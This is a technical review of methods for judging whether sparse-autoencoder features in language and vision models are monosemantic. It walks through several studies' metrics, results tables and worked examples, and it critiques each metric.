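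Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found a related problem before SAEs came into use on language models. They fed sentences to BERT, an earlier language model from Google, and looked at which ones most strongly activated each neuron in its final layer. Among questions from the website Quora, the top sentences for neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. Among Wikipedia passages, the top sentences began with a date and described an event. Among sentences from novels, they described characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Each set of examples suggested a clear but different meaning for the neuron.

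Bolukbasi and colleagues took 624,712 sentences from four collections and had two annotators look for patterns in sets of ten. The annotators did not know whether a set contained the sentences that most activated a neuron or random ones. Both found a pattern for 80% of the neurons, compared with 14% of the random sets. On average, each neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections.

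Bolukbasi and colleagues also tested directions chosen at random, and both annotators found patterns for 82% of them. This is the most worrying result, because there is no reason to expect a random direction to represent anything in the model. They attribute it mainly to the geometry of BERT's activations. Similar sentences have similar activation vectors, so the ten sentences furthest along any direction often resemble one another. Each collection of sentences also occupies its own region of the space, so changing the collection changes which group of similar sentences is furthest along a direction. They also attribute the result partly to the annotators, who differed a good deal in how readily they saw patterns.

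Some directions did have a consistent meaning. In any one collection, 23% to 30% of word–neuron pairs showed a steady trend, with a common word becoming more or less frequent as the neuron's activation rose. Only 1.9% of pairs showed the same trend in all four collections, but this is still far more than chance would produce.

It's unclear how much of this carries over to SAE features, which, unlike BERT's neurons, are inactive on most inputs. Using more varied text should help. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that consistent top examples mean more when they come from several kinds of text, but accepts that the illusion could persist if a neuron's strongest activations all came from one kind. The choice of text does matter for SAEs. Paulo and colleagues found that 15% of the features in one large SAE never fired on 10 million tokens of web text, but only 1% never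 fired on text closer to the SAE's training data.

They also compared explanations written from the strongest activations with explanations written from the whole range. Those based on the strongest activations were more concise and specific, but much worse at predicting weak activations. Those based on the whole range covered more of it but were sometimes too vague to be useful. A test that used only the strongest activations would not have shown this trade-off.

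### A test that ranks inputs by strength

Zhang and Wang designed a test that covers a feature's whole range and separates the features that are most active from the rest. They measure a feature's dominance on an input by its share of the total activation:

$$\rho_i(x) = \frac{f_i(x)}{\sum_{j=1}^{F} f_j(x)}$$

and average this over inputs. Dominance is very uneven. In the median SAE, the ten features that fire most often supply 7.8% of the activation on an input, out of a dictionary of thousands, and 3.3% of features account for half of the total. An average over randomly chosen features therefore mostly describes features that contribute very little. Dominance is not the same as importance to the model, however, since a feature can be very active without having much effect on the output.

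For each SAE, Zhang and Wang sorted the features into quarters by dominance and sampled 20 from each. A small language model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, was given the 20 passages that activated a feature most strongly and prompted to explain the feature in at most 15 words. The same model then answered 20 questions about the feature. In each, it had to rank three new passages, one each from the high, middle and low parts of the feature's range, using only the explanation. An answer counted only if the whole ranking was correct. Three passages can be ordered in six ways, so a guess is right about 17% of the time.

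Rare features were excluded, because a feature had to fire in at least 80 passages, typically out of a sample of 1,600 passages of 16 tokens each. At a rate of 0.01% of tokens, the Socrates and Los Angeles feature would fire about three times in such a sample. The results therefore apply to fairly common features and provide little evidence about highly specific ones like the Golden Gate Bridge feature.

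Zhang and Wang tested more than 600 SAEs and 28,000 features. The judge ranked the passages perfectly 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of features, and 64.1% of the time for the rest. This difference of 2.3 percentage points is small, but it is very unlikely to be due to chance, and 65.2% of the SAEs showed it. Both figures are well above the 17% expected from random ranking, so most explanations captured something real.

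The SAEs came in seven architectures, which differ mainly in how they enforce sparsity.

| Architecture | Most dominant quarter (%) | Least dominant quarter (%) | Gap between the most dominant quarter and the rest (points) | Median features active per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 61.5 | 69.9 | −5.9 | 49 |
| Matryoshka | 61.6 | 66.5 | −4.0 | 50 |
| TopK | 59.2 | 64.6 | −5.1 | 100 |
| PAnneal | 67.1 | 72.3 | −3.2 | 292 |
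| Standard ReLU | 60.5 | 62.1 | −1.1 | 354 |
| JumpReLU | 58.7 | 58.0 | +1.1 | 682 |
| Gated | 60.8 | 60.6 | +1.7 | 1,383 |

JumpReLU and Gated SAEs showed no deficit. Zhang and Wang suspect this is because these SAEs were barely sparse, and the table fits this explanation, since the gap generally shrinks as more features are active. The median Gated SAE had more features active on an input than the activation vector had numbers. Zhang and Wang also trained SAEs on artificial data, where they could control sparsity directly. All 15 JumpReLU SAEs trained on this data showed a significant deficit, but only 3 of the 15 Gated ones did, so low sparsity may not fully explain the result for Gated SAEs.

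The gap also depends on the model. It was 6.3 points for one set of SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, a small open model, but SAEs trained on GPT-2 Small had a 2.7-point gap in the opposite direction. Zhang and Wang then tested larger models and found a deficit in 75% of the SAEs on Gemma-2-9B, and in 42%, 50% and 42% of those on three sizes of Qwen3, Alibaba's open model family. They present this as evidence that the deficit extends to larger models. But about half of the SAEs would show a deficit even if dominance made no difference, so the Qwen3 results are little evidence of a general tendency in those models.

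Several checks support the main result for the smaller models. The gap remained when Zhang and Wang allowed longer explanations, and when they compared dominant features with others that fired about equally often. It also remained, on average, when they used a much stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as explainer, judge or both. The size of the gap depended heavily on which models explained and judged, ranging from 3.3 to 18.8 points on the six SAEs in that comparison.

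### A mixed feature or a poor explanation

A low ranking score could mean that a feature has several meanings, that its explanation is bad, or that the explanation correctly identifies the feature's one meaning but gives no information about activation strength. The Socrates example shows how these possibilities get mixed up. Suppose the low passage in each question contains neither trigger, and the judge guesses whenever the explanation does not distinguish two passages.

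| What activates the feature | Explanation | Expected perfect rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Socrates only, at varying strengths | "Socrates" | 50% |
| Socrates and Los Angeles, equally often at every strength | "Socrates" | 29% |
| Socrates and Los Angeles, equally often at every strength | "Socrates or Los Angeles" | 50% |
| Socrates strongly, Los Angeles weakly | "Socrates, or less strongly Los Angeles" | 100% |

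The test penalises an explanation that leaves out a meaning. But a feature with two meanings can score 100% if its explanation lists both, even though a feature with one meaning can score 50%. Zhang and Wang limited the length of explanations partly to discourage such lists, but six words are enough to list both meanings here.

Some of Zhang and Wang's other results suggest that activation strength is a large part of the problem. They took two SAEs with deficits of 11.8 and 9.5 points and gave the same features a yes-or-no test. The deficit disappeared, and dominant features scored very slightly higher than the rest. If dominant features often had a second meaning that the explanation missed, they should do worse on both tests. The sample is small, and Zhang and Wang chose these SAEs because they had a deficit. Still, the result fits better with explanations that correctly describe when these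 features fire but are worse at describing how strongly.

The explanations support the same conclusion. Dominant features that scored badly tended to have explanations about XML tags and their attributes. Those that scored well had explanations about commas, conjunctions and other general patterns. "XML tags" may well be a single concept, but that explanation doesn't help in deciding which of three passages full of XML tags activates the feature most.

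Raising the word limit for explanations from 15 to 60 also increased accuracy across all features, from 57.3% to 60.2%. Changing this one instruction made a bigger difference (2.9 points) than the gap between dominant features and the rest (2.3 points), though it did not close that gap.

The best evidence that dominant features are more mixed comes from the artificial data, where the concepts are known, so no language model is needed as a judge. Zhang and Wang measured how reliably a feature's best-matching concept was present when the feature fired, correcting for how common the concept was. A score of 1 means always, and 0 means no more often than chance. Dominant features scored lower at all six SAE widths, averaging 0.08 to 0.09 compared with 0.10 to 0.11 for the others, but these scores are so low that hardly any of the features matched a single concept well. It is hard to know what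 this implies for SAEs trained on real language models.

A low score may also mean that the feature is easier to understand from its effects. Paulo and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words about reputation. Explanations of the inputs that activate it score only 0.6 on detection, but one word is enough to describe its effect.

Zhang and Wang have shown that, in many small models, the most active features are explained slightly less well by language models than others are, but not that these features have more meanings. Tests with labelled concepts are better suited to checking this because they do not depend on explanations of the features.

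### Features that add the same direction

Zhang and Wang also compared features' decoder directions, which input-based tests don't measure. They called two features redundant if their directions were within about 45 degrees of each other (a cosine of at least 0.7). In the median SAE, features in the most dominant quarter had 1.64 times as many redundant partners as the average active feature.

Zhang and Wang call it feature sharding when several features add nearly the same direction in different contexts. The training loss does little to prevent this. If two features always fired together at the same strength, replacing them with a single feature in their combined direction would give the same reconstruction without raising the penalty, and would usually lower it. Merging features that fire on different inputs doesn't lower the penalty, even if they add exactly the same vector.

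The main example comes from an SAE with 65,536 features trained on Pythia-160M. One feature fires on "the", and another on possessives such as "whose" and the ending "'s". The two features' decoder directions have a cosine of 0.74, but the encoder weights that determine when they fire have a cosine of only 0.21. In a sample of text, the feature for "the" fired 316 times and the possessive feature 57 times, with only 7 cases in common.

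Zhang and Wang tested whether the two directions have the same effect, using 18 unfinished phrases, such as "The campaign's central", in which neither feature was active on the last word. Adding either direction at that word raised the model's score for "aim" as the next word in most of the phrases. The average increase was 0.56 for one direction and 0.61 for the other. The average effect was 0.47 higher than that of control features with unrelated directions.

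This is reasonable evidence of a shared effect, but it concerns a single word, chosen after some exploration. "The" and "whose" both come before nouns, and "aim" is a noun, so the shared direction might only mean that a noun is coming. The features could be two pieces of one concept or two concepts with a common effect, depending on the level of detail. Judged by their inputs, both could easily count as monosemantic. Someone explaining why the model wrote "aim" might then credit "the" in one sentence and a possessive in another, without noticing that both features had added much the same thing.

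Sharding does not seem to be the usual reason for redundancy. Among pairs with similar directions, 21.5% fired at largely separate positions, but so did 80% of comparable control pairs with dissimilar directions. Zhang and Wang had GPT-5.6 Sol read examples from the separated pairs without telling it which were controls. It consistently described 15.8% of the pairs with similar directions as two varieties of one thing, such as "they" and "he or she", compared with 3.3% of the controls. About half of the pairs had too few examples to judge. A larger group, 29.9% of pairs with similar directions, fired on mostly the same inputs, a kind of duplication that a sparsity penalty should discourage.

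## Testing language-model features against labelled concepts

Researchers can also test features without written explanations, by running the model on text that people have labelled, such as words marked as nouns or verbs, and checking whether each feature's activations differ between labels. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* points out that there is no consensus on how to measure monosemanticity. The tests based on labelled text, for example, measure quite different properties from one another.

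### Features shared between classes

The broadest comparison is *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, by Moghis Fereidouni and colleagues at the University of Kentucky. They compared SAE features with the original units of two models, Gemma-2-2B and an 8-billion-parameter version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. They used five datasets: words labelled with four parts of speech, words labelled with seven types of named entity, news stories on four topics, short texts expressing six emotions, and DBpedia encyclopedia entries in 14 categories.

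Fereidouni and colleagues listed the 80 units with the highest average activation for each class in a dataset, then measured overlap by dividing the number of units on every list by the number on at least one. For parts of speech, the overlap was about 38% for Gemma's own units and about 18% for an SAE with roughly 16,000 features (16k). An overlap of 18% means that between 18 and 37 of the 80 features on each list appeared on all four lists, depending on how the other features were shared.

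An SAE with roughly 65,000 features (65k) had less overlap than the 16k SAE on every dataset. The order stayed the same when Fereidouni and colleagues chose the most active units by a different rule. At one setting of that rule, the overlap for parts of speech was 42% for Gemma's units, 19% for the 16k SAE and 13% for the 65k SAE.

The comparison is a weaker test of the SAEs than it seems, because the units that Fereidouni and colleagues call neurons are the entries of the residual stream, which have no ReLU to make them more likely to line up with concepts. The result shows that SAE features are shared less between concepts than these fairly arbitrary axes are, but not that they are shared less than the neurons inside a layer.

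### How well activations separate the classes

Counting shared units ignores how strongly they fire. A feature might be active on both nouns and verbs but much more active on verbs. Fereidouni and colleagues therefore designed a separability score, which compares the whole distribution of a unit's activations on each class. Let $p_i$ be the distribution for class $i$, out of $k$ classes, and let $M$ be the average of these distributions. The score for one unit is

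$$D = \sqrt{\frac{H(M) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} H(p_i)}{\log_2 k}}$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure in bits of how spread out a distribution is. This is the Jensen–Shannon distance, scaled to run from 0 to 1. It is 0 if the unit behaves identically on every class and 1 if the distributions don't overlap at all. The score for a whole layer or SAE is the average over its units.

Suppose a feature's activation is always either high or low, and is high on 80% of nouns and 20% of verbs. The average distribution is half high and half low, which has an entropy of 1 bit. The distributions for nouns and verbs each have an entropy of $-0.8\log_2 0.8 - 0.2\log_2 0.2$, or about 0.72 bits. The difference is 0.28, and its square root is 0.53. With two classes, $\log_2 k$ is 1, so the score is 0.53.

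| High on nouns | High on verbs | Separability score | Correct guesses of noun or verb from the activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 70% | 30% | 0.34 | 70% |
| 80% | 20% | 0.53 | 80% |
| 90% | 10% | 0.73 | 90% |
| 100% | 0% | 1 | 100% |

These cases give a rough sense of the measured scores below, although the conversion is not exact for more than two classes.

| Units | Parts of speech | News topics | Emotions | DBpedia | Named entities |
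|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B's own | 0.343 | 0.366 | 0.322 | 0.405 | 0.308 |
| 16k SAE, L0 of 285 | 0.425 | 0.567 | 0.389 | 0.543 | 0.511 |
| 16k SAE, L0 of 116 | 0.539 | 0.650 | 0.431 | 0.621 | 0.581 |
| 65k SAE, L0 of 197 | 0.549 | 0.626 | 0.407 | 0.644 | 0.537 |
| 65k SAE, L0 of 93 | 0.600 | 0.709 | 0.446 | 0.680 | 0.621 |
| DeepSeek-R1's own | 0.367 | 0.366 | 0.291 | 0.436 | 0.325 |
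| DeepSeek-R1 SAE | 0.597 | 0.698 | 0.643 | 0.718 | 0.698 |

Every SAE scored higher than the model's own units on every dataset. For parts of speech, the score rose from 0.343 to 0.539 with the sparser 16k SAE and to 0.600 with the sparser 65k one, a clear improvement but still far from full separation. Sparsity seems to matter about as much as width, whose benefits Fereidouni and colleagues emphasise. The 16k SAE with an L0 of 116 beat the 65k SAE with an L0 of 197 on three of the five datasets.

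Some of the improvement may also be an artefact. A unit scores 1 if all its activations come from one class, so a feature that fires on only one word in the dataset scores 1, whatever it means. If four classes are equally common, a feature that fires on two words at random has a one-in-four chance of scoring 1. Wider and sparser SAEs are likely to have more of these rare features. The residual stream's entries are active on every input, so their scores can't be inflated this way. Fereidouni and colleagues excluded rarely active features from their later experiments on removing concepts, but the score's definition has no such cutoff.

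A feature can also score highly while responding to several concepts. One that always fired at a strength of 10 on nouns, 20 on verbs, 30 on adjectives and 40 on adverbs would score 1. Fereidouni and colleagues accept this because they think a feature that responds to several concepts may still count as monosemantic if its activations distinguish between them. Under the working definition given earlier, this feature is not monosemantic over its whole range. More accurately, the score measures how much one can learn about the class from a feature's activation.

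### Removing one concept and keeping the others

If features keep concepts apart, it should be possible to suppress one concept without damaging the rest. Fereidouni and colleagues tested this at the last layer, just before the model chooses its answer. Their own method estimates how likely it is that a given activation came from the target concept, assuming that all concepts are equally common:

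$$\pi_i(a) = \frac{p_i(a)}{\sum_{m=1}^{k} p_m(a)}$$

The method multiplies the activation $a$ by $1 - \pi_i(a)$ if $a$ is within 2.5 standard deviations of the unit's average for the target concept. For example, if the only two concepts are nouns and verbs, and an activation of 30 is nine times as common on nouns as on verbs, removing nouns reduces it to 3. The method barely changes activations that are typical of verbs.

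Selectivity here is the drop in the model's accuracy on the target concept minus the average drop on the other concepts. The table shows the results, in percentage points, for the paper's method on Gemma-2-2B.

| Dataset | Gemma's own units | 16k SAE (L0 of 116) | 65k SAE (L0 of 93) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 22.4 | 21.6 | 30.2 |
| News topics | 34.7 | 58.2 | 60.1 |
| Emotions | 5.1 | 26.5 | 23.1 |
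| DBpedia | 11.3 | 31.2 | 39.9 |
| Named entities | 7.9 | 37.7 | 50.7 |

SAE features were more selective than the model's own units in 38 of 40 comparisons, which covered four Gemma SAEs, five datasets and two measures of selectivity. This is probably the study's best evidence that SAE features are more useful for handling concepts separately, because it doesn't depend on the separability score.

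However, the SAEs' advantage disappeared when Fereidouni and colleagues set the most active units for a concept to zero. The SAEs then did better in only 19 of 40 comparisons. In the sparser 65k SAE, zeroing the features most active for one part of speech reduced accuracy by 67.6 points both on that part of speech and on the others, so those features were evidently needed for the other parts of speech too.

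Removal through the DeepSeek-R1 SAE was also more selective on four of the five datasets, but it did far more damage to the model's general ability to predict text. Perplexity, the usual measure of this ability, is higher when predictions are worse. Removing parts of speech with Fereidouni and colleagues' method raised perplexity by 0.27 through the model's own units and by 7.1 through the SAE. On the other four datasets, the increase was 11 to 79 times as large with the SAE. On Gemma-2-2B, however, removal through the sparser 65k SAE did less damage than removal through the model's own units on four of the five datasets.

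Fereidouni and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.77 between the separability score and the average selectivity of the four methods that only partly suppress activations. They take this as evidence that separability predicts how precisely a concept can be removed. But they pooled the SAEs with the models' own units, which score low on both measures, so the correlation could largely reflect the gap between these two groups. With the method described above, the Gemma SAE that had the lowest separability of the four for both parts of speech and news topics gave the most selective removal on both.

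### Words with two senses

Ambiguous words allow a much finer test. In *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) used 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word. The word has the same meaning in both sentences in half of the pairs, and different meanings in the other half. For example, one pair uses "space" for where astronauts walk and for a gap between someone's teeth. For each sentence, they recorded which SAE feature was most active on the shared word. Ideally, the most active feature would be the same when the meanings match and different when they don't.

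They ran this test, called PS-Eval, on publicly available SAEs for three small models.

| Model | Same strongest feature, same meaning | Same strongest feature, different meanings | Pairs classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 94% | 62% | 66% |
| Pythia-70M | 72% | 68% | 51% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 74% | 70% | 52% |

Half of the pairs use a word in the same sense and half use it in different senses, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. For Gemma-2-2B, two uses of a word in different senses were almost as likely to share a strongest feature as two uses in the same sense. The SAE for GPT-2 Small did better, but it still failed to separate most of the pairs with different meanings. Minegishi and colleagues also trained their own SAEs on GPT-2 Small. The share of pairs classified correctly rose from 60% with 6,144 features to 67% with 49,152, and then stopped improving.

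These results are poor, but they don't show that the features are polysemantic. A feature that responds to the word "space" in every sense has one meaning if the labelled concepts are words, but several if they are word senses. The SAE might also represent the sense with another, weaker feature that the test leaves out. Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge that the strongest feature may be unrelated to the word's meaning, and suggest that future tests compare all the active features.

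The model may also not yet represent the word's sense at the layer being tested. Most of the experiments used the fourth of GPT-2 Small's 12 layers, and Minegishi and colleagues found that SAEs separated different senses more often from about the sixth layer onwards. If an early layer represents only the word, even a perfect SAE for that layer would fail the test.

A pair can also pass for the wrong reason. Minegishi and colleagues examined what the strongest features represented by looking at which next tokens each feature's decoder direction would make more likely. For "space" in the astronaut sentence, these included "flight", "shuttle" and "gravity", which fit the intended sense. For "ball" in a sentence about a dance, they included "oons", "istics" and "park". Minegishi and colleagues connect "park" with a social gathering, but the three tokens look more like endings for "balloons",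 "ballistics" and "ballpark". The feature seems to represent "ball" as the start of a longer word. The pair still counts as a success because a different feature was strongest in the sentence about a ball rolling into a pocket.

Minegishi and colleagues also conclude that SAE designs with a better trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity are not necessarily better at separating meanings. The standard ReLU SAE had an F1 score of 0.76, compared with 0.67 for the better JumpReLU SAE and at most 0.66 for TopK. These scores are weaker evidence than they appear, because an SAE with the same strongest feature on every input would also have an F1 score of 0.67. Judging by its other scores, one of the TopK SAEs classified about 67% of pairs correctly, matching the best result in the comparison of widths. The ReLU SAE was also barely sparse, with an average of 531 active features for activation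 vectors of 768 numbers.

### Whether one feature is enough to detect a concept

Härle, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity*, approached the problem from the other direction, asking whether each concept has a feature of its own. Their Feature Monosemanticity Score uses decision trees, classifiers that ask a series of yes-or-no questions about the features' activations. The first question uses the feature that best predicts whether the concept is present. Let $a$ be the accuracy of this feature alone and $a'$ the accuracy of the best remaining feature once they remove it. The score for the concept is

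$$\text{FMS} = a \times \frac{L + G}{2}, \qquad L = 2(a - a')$$

where $G$ is 1 minus the average gain in accuracy from letting the tree use more features. $L$ is high if no other feature could replace the best one, and $G$ is high if other features have little to add.

In Härle and colleagues' worked example, the best feature of a publicly available SAE for Llama 3 8B detects a concept with 75% accuracy. Removing it lowers the accuracy to 70%, so $L$ is 0.10. $G$ is 0.79, which makes the score $0.75 \times (0.10 + 0.79)/2$, or about 0.33 (they give 0.34, presumably because they did not round the inputs).

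They then trained two SAEs of their own on Llama 3 8B and scored them on 26 concepts: toxicity, Shakespearean style and 24 kinds of private information, such as names and phone numbers. One was an ordinary SAE, and the other was a guided SAE, which had an extra term in its training loss that assigned one feature to each labelled concept. The table compares the two SAEs' average results with three hypothetical cases.

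| Case | $a$ | $L$ | $G$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.76 | 0.27 |
| Guided SAE | 0.86 | 0.29 | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| One perfect feature, others uninformative | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two identical perfect features | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| No feature carries any information | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |

The ordinary SAE needed an average of 41 features to match the accuracy of the guided SAE's single best feature. Härle and colleagues conclude that ordinary SAEs spread concepts over many features. That seems right for this SAE, but it was unusual because it had 2,048 active features on each token, several times as many as the Claude 3 Sonnet SAEs, and its training text came from the labelled datasets. The guided SAE's advantage is unsurprising, since it was trained on the same kinds of labels that the test uses.

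The score gives 0.25 to an SAE that contains no information about a concept, so the ordinary SAE's 0.27 looks barely better than that, even though its best features were 70% accurate. It also gives only 0.5 to a perfect detector that has a duplicate. Much of the score therefore measures what Zhang and Wang call non-redundancy (one feature per concept), not monosemanticity. A feature that detected toxic text perfectly but also fired on recipes could still score 1 if the labelled dataset contained no recipes.

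### General features and mixed features

The objection raised earlier about a feature for French text applies to all these tests. A feature that responds to several labelled classes may represent one general concept rather than several unrelated ones. For example, a medicine feature that fired equally often and equally strongly on medical nouns and medical verbs would get a low separability score for parts of speech.

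This is a particular problem for the overlap test. A feature usually has to fire often to be among the 80 with the highest average activation, and features that fire often are more likely to represent something general, such as formal writing. The 18% overlap for parts of speech could therefore consist of general features and mixed ones in any proportion.

Fereidouni and colleagues looked more closely at a few units that separated the news topics well. One story, labelled "business", was about Microsoft and Dell winning a software contract from the US Air Force. The units' activations for it were within the usual range for business stories but closer than usual to those for science and technology. Five other stories that mixed topics showed the same pattern. Fereidouni and colleagues interpret this as polysemanticity, with each unit mainly tracking one topic but also responding to another.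 But a unit that responded only to how technical a story was would behave the same way on the Microsoft story. Telling these explanations apart would require further labels, such as ratings of how technical each business story is.

The level of detail causes a similar difficulty for toxicity, which had the lowest score of the three groups of concepts in the guided SAE. Härle and colleagues suggest that toxicity is hard to isolate in one feature because it includes hate speech, profanity and other things. An SAE with a separate monosemantic feature for each of these would do badly on a test for toxicity.

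The labels can also make a polysemantic feature look monosemantic. A feature that fires only on "Socrates" and "Los Angeles" would separate nouns from other parts of speech perfectly, because both are nouns, but it would fail a test with separate labels for people and places. The 65k SAE has about 16,000 features per part-of-speech label, of which there are four, so most of the distinctions its features could draw are within a single part of speech.

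## Features extracted from vision models

Work on mixed units in vision models is older than sparse autoencoders (SAEs). In 2016, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune grouped the images that activated a unit and generated a separate picture for each group. One example was a grocery store unit, which has to respond to both rows of produce and storefronts. That unit has one meaning even though its images look very different, whereas the InceptionV1 neuron that responds to cats and cars seemed to have several. In 2024, Dreyer and colleagues split polysemantic neurons into purer features by identifying the circuits that feed them. Most researchers now use SAEs for this purpose.

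### From patches to features

A vision transformer divides an image into a grid of square patches. A 224 × 224 pixel image with 16 × 16 pixel patches has 196 patches. The model computes an activation vector for each patch, much as a language model does for each token, and often one more vector that summarises the whole image. Researchers can train an SAE on either kind of vector, but only patch vectors let them mark where in the image a feature is active, because a feature from the summary vector has a single activation for the whole image.

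OpenAI's CLIP pairs an image encoder with a text encoder and learns to give an image and its caption similar vectors. Meta's DINO image encoders learn from images alone. Chatbots that accept pictures, such as Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL, pass image patches and text tokens through the same layers, so a single SAE can learn from both, and one feature may then fire on pictures as well as words.

### What an image feature can mix

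A photograph of a bench also shows wood, legs, grass and daylight, and an SAE has no information about which of these belong together. In *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, Liao, Yang and Wei (2026) looked for the feature in Qwen2.5-VL whose active patches best covered a given object. The best feature for a park bench also fired on grass, and the best one for a hat also fired on the wearer's black suit. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) found similar cases when they matched features to human labels. For each case, the table adds a single meaning that could explain it.

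| Label | What else activated the feature or features | Possible single meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Bench | Grass | Park scenery |
| Hat | A black suit | Dark colour |
| Sports ball | A tennis scene with no ball in it | Tennis |
| Bird with orange upperparts | Birds with orange underparts | Orange plumage |
| Pug (in images) | The word "umpire" (in text) | None that is obvious |

Only the pug feature looks clearly polysemantic. In the first four cases, it is hard to tell whether the feature is mixed or the label is wrong. The tennis feature might combine an object with its usual background, or it might represent only tennis. The orange features seem to track a colour regardless of where it appears on the bird, which is a valid but less specific concept.

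Looking at more top images may not show whether a feature responds to balls or to tennis courts, because the two usually appear together. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) avoids this problem by feeding the model a blank white picture, amplifying one feature inside the vision encoder, and prompting the attached language model to describe the picture.

### The MonoSemanticity score

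Few images come with labels for everything they show, so Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, proposed a score that needs no labels. It measures how similar the images that activate a feature are to one another. A separate image encoder, usually DINOv2, turns each image into a vector, and the similarity $s_{nm}$ of images $n$ and $m$ is the cosine of the angle between their vectors. The feature's activations are rescaled so that the lowest in the image set is 0 and the highest is 1. Each pair of images gets a weight equal to the product of its two rescaled activations, $a_n a_m$, and the score is the weighted average similarity:

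$$\text{MS} = \frac{\sum_{n \neq m} a_n a_m\, s_{nm}}{\sum_{n \neq m} a_n a_m}$$

The paper's printed formula divides by the number of pairs, but the reported scores, which go up to 1.00, only make sense as weighted averages.

Suppose a feature activates on only three images in a large set, two of parrots (with rescaled activations of 1 and 0.8) and one of a ruler (0.1).

| Pair | Similarity | Weight | Similarity × weight |
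|---|---|---|---|
| Both parrots | 0.8 | 1 × 0.8 = 0.8 | 0.64 |
| First parrot and ruler | 0.1 | 1 × 0.1 = 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Second parrot and ruler | 0.1 | 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 | 0.008 |
| Total | | 0.98 | 0.658 |

The score is 0.658/0.98, or about 0.67. If the feature fired equally strongly on all three images, the score would be only 0.33.

Pach and colleagues trained SAEs on CLIP's summary vectors for the ImageNet photographs. The table shows the results for a Matryoshka SAE on CLIP's last layer. This type of SAE is trained to reconstruct the input from its first few features alone, as well as from all of them.

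| Units | Average (DINOv2 as encoder) | Highest and lowest (DINOv2) | Average (CLIP as encoder) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP's own 768 | 0.01 | 0.01 and 0.01 | 0.48 |
| 768 SAE features | 0.16 | 0.82 and 0.01 | 0.59 |
| 3,072 SAE features | 0.23 | 0.89 and −0.03 | 0.62 |
| 12,288 SAE features | 0.19 | 0.91 and −0.07 | 0.59 |
| 49,152 SAE features | 0.13 | 1.00 and −0.12 | 0.54 |

SAE features scored higher than CLIP's own units even when there were equal numbers of each, so the improvement doesn't come only from having more units. Sparser SAEs also scored higher, but they reconstructed the activations less accurately. An SAE with one active feature per image explained 31% of the variance in the activations, while one with 50 explained 75%.

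The average score of SAE features was at most 0.23 in any layer, far below the 0.9 scored by features that fired on close-ups of koalas or on hockey. The extreme scores at large widths may not mean much, because rare features can easily score very high or very low. If a feature fires on only two images, its score is the similarity of that pair.

CLIP's own units are also at a disadvantage because they are active to some degree on every image, which has little to do with their meaning. For example, if a unit has a rescaled activation of 1 on ten images of parrots and about 0.5 on 990 other images, pairs of parrots supply only about 0.04% of the total weight, so the score is almost exactly the average similarity of any two images. An SAE feature that fired only on the same ten parrots would get a high score, even though the top ten images would be the same for both. This probably explains why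 CLIP's own units all have nearly identical scores, with a standard deviation of 0.0002. The comparison shows that SAE features are more selective, but it provides little evidence about whether the units' strongest activations are mixed.

### The check against human judgement

Pach and colleagues tested their score on 1,000 pairs of units, most of them SAE features. For each pair, three people saw the 16 images that most activated each unit and chose the set that looked more similar and more focused on one thing. The majority agreed with the score 79% of the time, averaged across different sizes of gap between the two units' scores. Agreement was 56% when the scores differed by less than 0.1, barely better than guessing, and above 90% when they differed by more than 0.5. The score is therefore good at telling a very coherent feature from an incoherent one, but much less reliable for gaps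 of 0.1 or 0.2, which separate most of the averages in the table.

The question was also about similarity, which differs from having one meaning. A feature for grocery stores would rank below a feature for koalas, even if each had one meaning, because stores vary more. Pach and colleagues' results show this bias toward narrow concepts. They trained a Matryoshka SAE on photographs of plants and animals, with groups of features sized to match levels of biological classification from kingdom to family. The first and most general group scored an average of 0.06, while the last and most specialised scored 0.24.

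One also cannot tell from a single score whether a feature responds to one varied concept or two narrow ones. If a feature fires equally on many parrots and many rulers, with similarities of 0.8 within each group and 0.1 between them, its score is about 0.45. A feature for one varied concept whose images all have a similarity of 0.45 gets the same score. If rulers make up only a tenth of the images in the first example, the score rises to 0.67, which would compare well with any average in the table.

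### How the encoder affects the score

The MonoSemanticity score of CLIP's own units ranged from 0.01 to 0.48, depending on the encoder used to compute it. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* attributes such differences to anisotropy, the tendency of some encoders' vectors to all point in roughly the same direction. The average cosine similarity between two images was 0.52 for CLIP, 0.33 for BLIP2 (another vision-language model) and 0.07 for DINOv3. MonoSemanticity scores followed the same order, whichever model the SAE came from. A score of 0.5 could therefore be excellent with one encoder but no better than chance with another.

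The study's alternative measure compares images by the SAE features they activate. For each pair of images that activate the feature being scored, it divides the number of features active on both by the number active on at least one. If two images each activate ten features and share four, the overlap is 4/16, or 0.25. The feature's score is the average over these pairs. A feature that fired on animals, textures, boats and food scored only 0.05 on this measure, even though its MonoSemanticity score was around 0.3. With DINOv3, which has low anisotropy, the two measures mostly agreed, with correlations above 0.75 in 16 of 18 SAEs. With CLIP, the correlations ranged from 0.22 to 0.90.

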